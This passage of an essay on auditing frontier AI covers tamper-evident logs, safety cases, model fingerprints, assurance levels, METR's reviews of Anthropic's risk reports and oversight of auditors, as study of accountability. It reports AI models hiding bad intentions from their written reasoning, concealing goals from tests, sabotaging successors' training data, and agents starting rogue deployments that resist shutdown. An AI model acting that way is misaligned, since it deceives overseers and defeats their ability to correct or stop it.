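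That survey ended in September 2023, and its searches were in English. Since then, UK AISI has released Inspect, a free program that runs tests and automatically logs prompts, settings and replies. These logs fill part of the gap in test records, but they do not show why a company approved a release.

Logging everything would not solve the problem either, because auditors would struggle to find what they need. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with the questions an auditor will ask and using them to decide what to log. On a health data platform they worked with, one question was whether the software had checked patients' consent before collecting their data. They blame manual, one-off audits partly on tools that do not work together, and the logs in their projects came in several incompatible formats.

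The best division of labour is for software to record versions, settings and times, and for people to write down reasons. A thousand transcripts of 2,000 words each take up about 12 megabytes, so storage space is not a good reason to discard them. Writing an explanation for each borderline case takes an auditor considerable time, which the contract should allow for.

### Safety cases

A safety case shows how findings support a conclusion, which a file of separate findings does not. Its author states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. British oil companies have had to write safety cases for offshore platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

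A safety case for the chatbot might begin with the claim that it is safe for teenagers. That claim rests on narrower claims about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and on a claim that the company notices when something goes wrong. The helpline finding supports only the self-harm claim. If somebody later overturns the finding, everyone can see which larger claims lose support. It is also easier to notice that the eating disorders claim has no evidence than it would be if the evidence were kept in a folder.

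Because the company writes the case to persuade, it has little reason to mention evidence that points the other way, such as complaints from parents. Auditors can correct for this by adding the best objections to each claim and recording how the company answered them. They should also ask whether the smaller claims are enough to support the main one. For example, a chatbot could handle self-harm, eating disorders and drugs perfectly and still encourage a 14-year-old to meet a stranger.

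### Logs that reveal tampering

A company that holds the transcripts could change them after a bad result. Auditors can make this detectable by linking the records with hashes. If H is the function that computes a hash and r₁, r₂ and so on are the transcripts, the log contains

h₁ = H(r₁), and then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

for each later transcript. Each code depends on the one before it, so changing transcript 400 changes every code from h₄₀₀ to h₁₀₀₀. The company could recompute all 601 of them, so the auditor gives h₁₀₀₀ to an outside witness on the day of the test. From then on, anyone with the log can recompute the last code and compare it with the witness's copy.

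A variant called a Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The auditor can prove that a transcript belongs to a log of 1,000 by supplying only about ten other hashes, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A regulator could therefore check one transcript without seeing the other 999.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs get 1 if the agent cannot change them but its provider can, and 2 if they have an outside witness. A 3 requires records from a protected part of a computer that signs a statement of which software ran, so nobody could have invented them beforehand. Most published test results probably deserve a 1 at best.

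A record can earn a high grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification service that monitored 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the program's limit. The hash of such a reading is valid, but it covers only the beginning of the page. The same could happen in the helpline test if the logging program cut off each transcript after 500 words and the chatbot described a method of self-harm around word 600.

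Ghanem and Al-Bander would therefore attach three facts to every important record: whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was excluded and why. This takes very little effort and catches a mistake that cryptography cannot.

### Fingerprints of a model

An auditor can also compute a hash of the model's weights, which identifies the model far more reliably than a name such as "version 4.2". But compressing the weights changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The hidden instructions and filters need separate hashes. If the company computes the hash, the auditor still has to trust that the company uses the same file to serve customers.

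An auditor can take a behavioural fingerprint of a model from outside by repeating the same prompts and comparing the replies. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models this way. At 11 of them, the replies differed from those produced by Meta's released weights.

A behavioural fingerprint can miss a narrow change. Suppose an update alters the replies to 2 percent of all prompts, and any altered reply is easy to spot. The chance that a random set of 50 prompts includes at least one affected prompt is

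1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

so the auditor would overlook the update about a third of the time. With 150 prompts the chance rises to 95 percent. If the update affects only conversations about self-harm, questions about cooking and history will never reveal it, however many the auditor sends. Some of the prompts should therefore come from the subject of the audit, and the company should not know which ones they are.

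The two kinds of fingerprint work best together, because the hashes prove that the company has kept the file the auditor tested, and the prompts give some evidence that customers are still using it.

### Full records and secrets

Auditors can keep a full record without publishing it. Companies may object that the record would expose trade secrets and help criminals, but that is a reason to limit who can read it rather than to go without one. In financial audits, investors read a few pages of the accountant's report, while the papers behind it stay with the audit firm, where a regulator can inspect them.

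Hazardous material needs extra care. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that full transcripts of a company's own tests help evaluators catch wrong methods and misleading results, but might reveal dangerous information. It suggests redacting details and restricting high-risk reports. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example question per test with the most sensitive parts removed, such as the name of a virus. Publishing only one question also does little to help a company train for the test.

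These compromises are reasonable for biology, where a detailed transcript could do real harm. They are much harder to justify for test settings such as the sampling temperature or the number of attempts, which would rarely help anyone build a weapon. The value of a third party's statement also depends on how reliable the third party is. The statement should list the documents they read, because "we have reviewed the method" could refer to a two-page summary.

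An embedded evaluator may not be allowed to take transcripts out of the company's offices. The company then holds the auditor's file and could delete it. The evaluator can take away the hashes and use them to detect any changes, but not to recover a deleted transcript. The contract should therefore require the company to keep the material for a fixed period, such as seven years, which is the rule for American accountants. A neutral organisation could hold an encrypted copy.

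Transcripts of real conversations add a privacy problem, since teenagers may have written about their own self-harm. Auditors should remove names and other identifying details before they compute the hashes, because removing them afterwards would make the log look tampered with.

### A full record of a poor test

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The thinking it was supposed to document had largely not been done. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

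AI audits can fail in the same way. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not of the test. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a highly graded but badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

The helpline file could be complete, with matching hashes and a reviewer's signature, and still mislead parents. Suppose each simulated teenager begins by typing "I'm 15", which switches the app to a stricter mode. Most real teenagers never mention their age, so they get the ordinary mode, which the auditor did not test. Another team that repeated the test would still get about 950.

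The transcripts contain the clue, so a good record at least makes it possible to find the mistake. To make that more likely, the auditor should also record why the test resembles real use and what evidence supports this. In this case, the auditor would have had to look at how real teenagers start their conversations.

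## Reporting how much the audit assures, and for how long

Few people will read the file on the helpline test. Parents will decide whether to trust the chatbot after reading a sentence or two about the test, perhaps on the company's website. Even an auditor who tested well and kept good records can mislead them if that summary gives more assurance than the work supports, or if it stays up after the company has changed the chatbot.

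### What readers think an audit promises

An "expectation gap" arises when the public takes a clean report as a guarantee although the auditor promised less. Naivety explains only part of this gap, though auditors tend to blame naive readers for it. In a New Zealand study published in 1993, Brenda Porter asked auditors, managers and the public what auditors should do, and compared the answers with what auditors were required to do and how well they did it. About 34 percent of the gap came from expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet. Half came from duties that people reasonably expected but the standards did not require, and 16 percent came from auditors doing their existing duties badly.

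A lack of standards probably explains even more of the gap in AI, where auditors have few to follow. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists mismatched expectations about assurance among the reasons AI audits are difficult. It also warns that people who discuss AI audits often make different assumptions about what an audit covers and when it takes place.

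A hurried reader can mistake even a carefully written evaluation for clearance. In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5, concluding that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR also wrote that its 38 hard software tasks had not been enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The tests measured what the model could do, not whether it would attack strangers, which it did in UK AISI's tests a month later.

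Readers may also mistake an evaluator's involvement for approval, especially when the company publishes the evaluator's text in its own system card. METR (2026) guarded against this in its summary for Opus 5.5 by stating that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. Such a disclaimer works best next to the conclusion, because many people will read no further.

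Companies can also leave out uncertainty when they summarise their own findings. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Describing the estimate as "about 2, and possibly more" would have informed readers better.

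### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier AI audit should state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level shows how much the auditor relied on the company's own claims and which mistakes could remain. The costs below are estimates that the paper calls very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Main evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss |
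|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests through an API, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews in several departments | Sloppy safety work; policies that staff ignore; hand-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
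| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full weights and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that no expert has thought of |

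The paper gives a sample conclusion for each level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor has reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor can see every major training run, and the records of computing power rule out hidden runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, hardware checks and cryptographic logs that are reliable even if the company tries to cheat confirm that it kept to agreed limits on dangerous training. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

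For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

The last column of the table is the best part of the scheme, because readers of an ordinary clean report rarely learn what the audit could have missed. The label "audit" is more doubtful at the lowest level, AAL-1, which by the paper's own account would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. Accountants who give limited assurance on a company's accounts call the work a "review", and METR uses the same word for its reports on Anthropic's risk assessments. If everyone called AAL-1 a review, fewer readers would expect too much of it.

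Audits at the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, do not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Until then, a company with an AAL-2 audit could advertise that it had reached the highest level available, even though the auditor had assumed that the company was not actively deceiving anyone.

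The levels also describe how hard the auditor looked, and not how often such an audit misses a problem. Suppose that 20 percent of companies have a certain serious problem, and that an audit finds it with probability d where it exists and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the company has the problem anyway is

0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

If d, the probability that the audit detects a problem that exists, is 0.4, a clean report lowers the chance that the problem exists from 20 percent to 13 percent. If d is 0.7, the chance falls to 7 percent, and if d is 0.95, to about 1 percent. For a problem that the company deliberately hides, d may be close to zero at AAL-1, and a clean report would then leave the chance at about 20 percent. Auditors could estimate d for some problems by planting known faults, as they can for AI auditors.

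An unfavourable finding takes much less work to support than a favourable one. An auditor who has seen a chatbot describe a method of self-harm knows that it can do so, even if the audit lasted one afternoon. The level of assurance therefore matters mostly when the result is favourable.

### How much changed in 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues compared outside assessment of AI companies' technical systems with the mature auditing they would like to see. The last column adds what has happened since.

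| | January 2026 | Mature auditing | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Standard reports with justified redactions | METR states whether redactions affected its conclusions, but there is no common format |
| Access | Mostly what any customer gets | Comparable to a trusted engineer's | Employee-like access for METR at Anthropic; narrower pilots at OpenAI |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical fields | More staff and longer visits, but still small teams |
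| Standards | Early proposals and individual contracts | Clear professional norms with consensus behind them | Evaluators use AEF-1, but still negotiate individual contracts |
| Monitoring | Single snapshots that last for an unknown time | Continuous, with automatic downgrading | Still snapshots, though more frequent at Anthropic |
| Scope | Mainly what models can do | The whole organisation | Some work on internal use, monitoring and training |
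| Scale | A few companies volunteer | Every frontier company takes part | Six companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on goodwill | Access and income are safe whatever the findings | Evaluators still depend on goodwill |
| Profession | A few specialists and government institutes | Many general and specialist auditors | Accenture has joined, but specialists remain scarce |

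Access and scope have improved the most. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR examined how four companies used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they had released the models. It asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

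The same exercise still depended heavily on goodwill. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling anyone, so a fifth company could have joined, expected a bad result and left without readers knowing. METR also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies too, so a lack of criticism of one company does not mean that company did well.

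### METR's first review of a sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning their successors' training data or hiding a weakness in code. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic gave METR: the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from Anthropic's tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a dangerous level of autonomy. The review took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October.

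METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusion would depend on. One was that training had not punished the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. A model punished for this may keep the intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

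METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had managed only one interview by the time of writing. It revealed no substantial inconsistencies, which is weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted the checklist, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would miss it 90 percent of the time, and 15 such interviews would all miss it about 21 percent of the time (0.9^15).

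METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", the computing power a company would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. These estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that the model could be reasoning badly by "instinct", without writing the reasoning down, although METR considered this unlikely. The final review listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 and six in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier issues. METR called an issue "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim without changing the overall conclusion.

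Brundage and colleagues place this review at AAL-1, which seems right. Its ten-week duration and METR's access to unredacted documents resemble AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor also reproduces some of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence, whereas METR relied mostly on what Anthropic told it.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and doubting the evidence

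METR's next review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, took three weeks in February and March 2026 and covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic again but criticised the argument more. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

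However, five of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident overall if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

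In its May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

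A reader who learns only that "METR agreed" will think the company proved its case. Reviewers should therefore give two verdicts, one on whether the claim is probably true and one on whether the company's evidence supports it. METR's later evidence was reassuring, but the company could not have had that evidence when it released the model.

The reviews varied a lot in depth during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and called the review relatively lightweight. It probably falls below AAL-1, because that level includes tests of the model.

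METR's November assessment was much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

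This assessment comes close to AAL-2, but only on how fast AI research at Anthropic is moving. It gives no information about whether spies could steal the model weights. A single level for "METR's audit of Anthropic" would be misleading, so auditors should state a level for each conclusion.

### How quickly a finding goes out of date

An accountant's opinion mostly covers a year that is already over. An AI auditor's conclusion covers a product that the company may change tomorrow.

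When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explicitly excludes. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covers models as of 15 July, but METR published it on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later.

Four days later, METR (2026) published its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2. It had made them on 23 September, before finishing its larger assessment, and told readers to consult that assessment for its broader view. Readers need at least a date on the conclusion, which METR provided.

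A finding can also become outdated without a new model. A company can edit the hidden instructions, loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a cheaper model. If the company has a 10 percent chance each week of making a change that matters to the finding, the chance that the finding still applies falls below half in the seventh week and to 28 percent (0.9^12) after 12 weeks.

### How aviation approves changes

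Aircraft also change, but regulators have rules for approving the changes before passengers fly. In the United States, a design change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A manufacturer can handle minor changes under a procedure the regulator has accepted, but for a major change it has to show that the altered aircraft still meets the rules. If a change is so extensive that it requires re-examining almost the whole aircraft, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

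Engineers who change aviation software can use the links between requirements, code and tests to find which tests to repeat. AI auditors can't narrow down the tests this way after a company retrains a model, because training on one subject can change the model's behaviour on another. They would have to repeat every test that supports a conclusion, and the model could still have new problems that those tests don't cover.

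Aviation's system also depends on someone classifying each change honestly. During flight tests of the 737 MAX, Boeing let the control software move the aircraft's tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and key engineers at the regulator did not know about the change. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator perceived undue pressure from management. An AI company with a launch date to meet has the same reason to call a change minor, so it should not make that decision alone.

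### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the auditor would flag the conclusion or lower its assurance level until someone has checked it. How often auditors check something would depend on how fast it changes. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automatic tests to monitor the product's behaviour continuously.

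Retesting at fixed intervals, such as every quarter under AIUC-1, is simpler to organise and sell. But an auditor who tests on 1 January and 1 April will miss a bad update that lasted from 10 January to 20 March.

Automatic monitoring fills that gap if the auditor sets a sensible threshold for the alarm. Suppose a chatbot failed 2 percent of the time in the audit, and a program now sends it 500 test messages a day, of which ten fail on average. An alarm set at 20 failures a day will go off by chance about once a year. If an update doubles the failure rate to 4 percent, the alarm has a better than even chance of going off on the first day and about a 90 percent chance within three days. If the rate rises only to 2.5 percent, the alarm will take about a month on average to go off. Pooling results over a week or a month helps the auditor catch such small changes sooner.

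The auditor should send the test messages from ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised them could send them to a better version of the chatbot. For models that only the company's staff can use, the program has to run inside the company, which requires lasting access that evaluators rarely have. The monitoring also covers only the behaviours somebody thought to test.

A reasonable objection to letting conclusions lapse automatically is that a company might postpone a security fix to keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. A rule could let a company install an urgent fix immediately and tell the auditor within two days. The conclusion would be provisional until the auditor had repeated the relevant tests.

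### Why nobody agrees on what counts as a material change

Accountants can measure most errors in money. By a common rule of thumb, an error of about 5 percent of pre-tax profit is material, meaning large enough to affect a reader's decisions. But in 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying on a percentage alone, because a small error can make a loss look like a profit.

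AI has no common unit for measuring change. The size of a change to the software is a poor guide to its effect, because one new sentence in the hidden instructions could affect every conversation with a teenager, while a week of extra training on chess might affect none. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus even on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. The European Union's code of practice has criteria for treating one model as "similarly safe" to another, but they think other uses will need their own criteria.

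Companies have tried using numerical thresholds to decide when a new assessment is due. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 called for a new full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Outsiders would struggle to enforce the compute threshold, since METR could not verify such estimates in its first review. Six months is also a long time now, given that METR published summaries on four Anthropic models between June and November 2026.

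The cost and length of audits make it harder to agree on which changes are material. If a company makes 20 updates a year and each requires an AAL-1 audit, the audits would cost $6 million to $12 million. At three weeks each, they would take 60 weeks if done one after another, so the company would need several teams working in parallel. Companies therefore want few changes to count as material, while cautious customers want many to count.

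A single definition would probably not work anyway, because the same change can matter for one conclusion and not for another. A one-percentage-point rise in wrong answers hardly matters for film recommendations but matters a great deal for advice on medicine doses. The auditor and the company could instead agree on the triggers for each conclusion before testing begins, and publish them with the result.

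Companies should compare each new version with the one the auditor tested. Suppose the trigger is a rise of one percentage point in the failure rate. If a company compares each update only with the previous one, ten updates that each add 0.3 points will raise the rate from 2 to 5 percent without setting off the trigger.

For the helpline test, the published conclusion might read:

> This is a **limited assurance** conclusion dated 20 November. In 1,000 test conversations, app version 8.1 suggested a helpline 952 times, against a pass mark of 950, and never described a method of self-harm. We tested for three days and did not cover eating disorders, drugs or teenagers who never mention their age. **This conclusion lapses on 20 February**, or earlier if the company retrains the model, edits its hidden instructions or loosens a filter, or if the app suggests a helpline in fewer than 93 percent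 of our 700 weekly test conversations.

The weekly limit is 93 percent, lower than the pass mark of 95, because the weekly figure varies by chance. Even if nothing about the app had changed, the figure would fall below 95 percent in more than a third of weeks, but below 93 percent in fewer than one week in 100.

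## Who checks the auditors

A parent who reads that conclusion cannot tell whether the auditor ran 1,000 test conversations. An investor who reads an accountant's opinion cannot tell whether the accountant did the work either, but there are other people whose job is to check. Hardly anyone has that job for AI audits, even though Illinois will require them from 2028 and six companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors.

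### Behind an accountant's signature

An American accountant must pass exams and get a state licence before signing a listed company's accounts. The accountant's firm must also register with the PCAOB, a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. Congress created it in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, which become binding when the SEC approves them, and its inspectors examine completed audits. It can fine a firm, bar a partner from auditing listed companies or cancel the firm's registration. Investors who lose money can also sue the firm.

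Outside finance, firms that certify factories or software companies often answer to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. Its assessors read the certifiers' files and observe some audits in person.

Exams and file reviews catch different faults. An exam keeps out people who never learned how to audit, but it doesn't stop a capable auditor who is behind schedule from skipping the stock count. A reviewer has to open the audit file to notice that. Until 2002, the large American audit firms mostly reviewed each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave its quality controls a clean report at about the time Enron went bankrupt. AI evaluators are a smaller and closer group than accountants, so I expect their reviews of each other to be at least as lenient.

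### What PCAOB inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors pick most audits because something about them looks risky, and a few at random. They usually read only parts of the file, such as the checks on a retailer's revenue or a bank's bad loans, and question the audit team. If they decide that the team signed its opinion without enough evidence, they describe the gap in a public report that names the audit firm but not its client. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays secret for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem in that time.

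In the 2024 inspections, 39 percent of the audits reviewed had a gap of this kind, down from 46 percent in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. A gap means that the auditor had not done enough to know that the accounts were right, not that the accounts were wrong.

The rates also overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors favor audits that are more likely to have problems. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 audits are risky and 40 percent of those have gaps, while only 10 percent of the other 800 do. The true rate is then 16 percent. If inspectors pick 90 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones, they will find gaps in about 37 of the 100. Even so, a rate of 20 percent at firms with a century of practice suggests that new AI auditors, whose files nobody inspects, are making many mistakes too.

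There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that refused them. Auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. In 2022 the PCAOB got full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for the first time, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. Its first two reports on these firms covered eight audits, seven of which had serious gaps.

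Firms can also cheat on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired helped them, as did a PCAOB employee who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG staff then reviewed some of the files again before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for this. An inspector of AI auditors would hire from the few organisations it inspects, so its staff would face the same temptation to leak inspection plans.

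The PCAOB has also been politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The PCAOB's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, and in January 2026 the SEC named a new chair and three other new members. A similar body for AI would need some protection from sudden changes like these.

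### How Wirecard got past its overseers

Wirecard was listed in Germany, not the United States, so the PCAOB had no authority over its audit. But Germany had its own version of nearly every layer: licensed auditors, binding standards, an audit regulator (APAS), a private panel that checked listed companies' accounts, and a financial supervisor (BaFin).

The *Financial Times* had been publishing doubts about Wirecard since 2015. In February 2019, BaFin responded to a fall in the share price by banning bets against the shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. It also asked the private panel to examine Wirecard's accounts. The panel had about 15 employees and gave the case mainly to one of them. It had not finished when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later.

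Meanwhile, EY kept approving the accounts. According to the *Financial Times*, for several years EY did not ask a bank in Singapore directly about the large sums Wirecard supposedly kept there, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. The fraud came to light only after Wirecard's board, under pressure, hired KPMG for a special investigation. KPMG could not confirm that a large part of the business existed. Two banks in the Philippines then told EY that the documents about Wirecard's money there were fake.

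The head of APAS admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work, and he lost his job. In 2023 APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in Germany for two years.

The most useful lesson for AI is that an inspector who only reads files can be fooled by the same forgeries as the auditor. A forged bank letter looks fine in a file, and so do transcripts from a chatbot version that no customer uses. Inspectors should therefore repeat a few tests themselves, as the engineers did with the chimneys in Gujarat. They also need rules about owning shares in AI companies, enough staff to finish a difficult case, and a way to receive tips from journalists and employees, who in the Wirecard case knew more than the regulators did.

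The Wirecard case is weaker evidence against having overseers at all. German officials had warnings and were slow or unwilling to act on them, but without any regulator the auditor would have been under even less pressure. Audit failures also get far more publicity than cases where an auditor called the bank because an inspector might ask about it.

### Certifiers and assessors in Europe

In AI, oversight of auditors is most developed for certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI requirements to the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certifier has to show that its auditors understand AI systems and their risks, that it gives them enough time for each audit, and that it keeps consulting apart from certifying. An accreditation body can check this and suspend a certifier that falls short. However, certifiers can generally sell certificates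 without accreditation, so a customer has to look for the accreditation mark. ISO/IEC 42006 is also written for auditors who examine policies and routines, so it doesn't cover a team that spends three weeks attacking a model's safeguards.

The European Union's AI Act mostly lets companies assess their own compliance, including those that sell high-risk hiring or credit-scoring tools. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, examine some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already needed an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. National authorities approve notified bodies, require them to be independent of the companies they assess, and can withdraw approval.

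Europe has used this arrangement for medical devices for decades. Its worst failure there involved PIP, a French maker of breast implants. The notified body TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality system for years while PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP hid the silicone before each one. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. European law now requires surprise visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years. An AI company could just as easily turn on stricter filters for the week of an audit, so surprise tests would be useful for AI too.

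Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to let independent outsiders evaluate the most capable general-purpose models for the gravest risks. They may skip the outside evaluation if a model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. Because there are so few specialist evaluators, the second exception could apply fairly often. The code describes the expertise evaluators should have, but it doesn't set up a register of them or require anyone to inspect their work.

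### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), although the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary describes the audit requirement as contentious among some industry groups. The governor signed the bill in July. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later to give companies time to prepare.

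The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies in full to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. A company that builds a frontier model with less computing power falls outside it.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people who understand the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could probably meet this requirement by subcontracting to specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has an established meaning in American financial auditing, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI safety, so one auditor could choose AEF-1 and another a general standard for checking compliance.

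Under the Act's independence rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly covers shares, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as its auditor while owning part of it. It is much less clear whether the term covers a consultancy's income from helping other businesses use the developer's models, as Accenture does with Claude. The audit report must list individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but these do not disqualify the firm.

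Europe's rules for auditing large online platforms are stricter than Illinois's. They bar auditors who sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, and an auditor must leave after ten years. Illinois has neither restriction.

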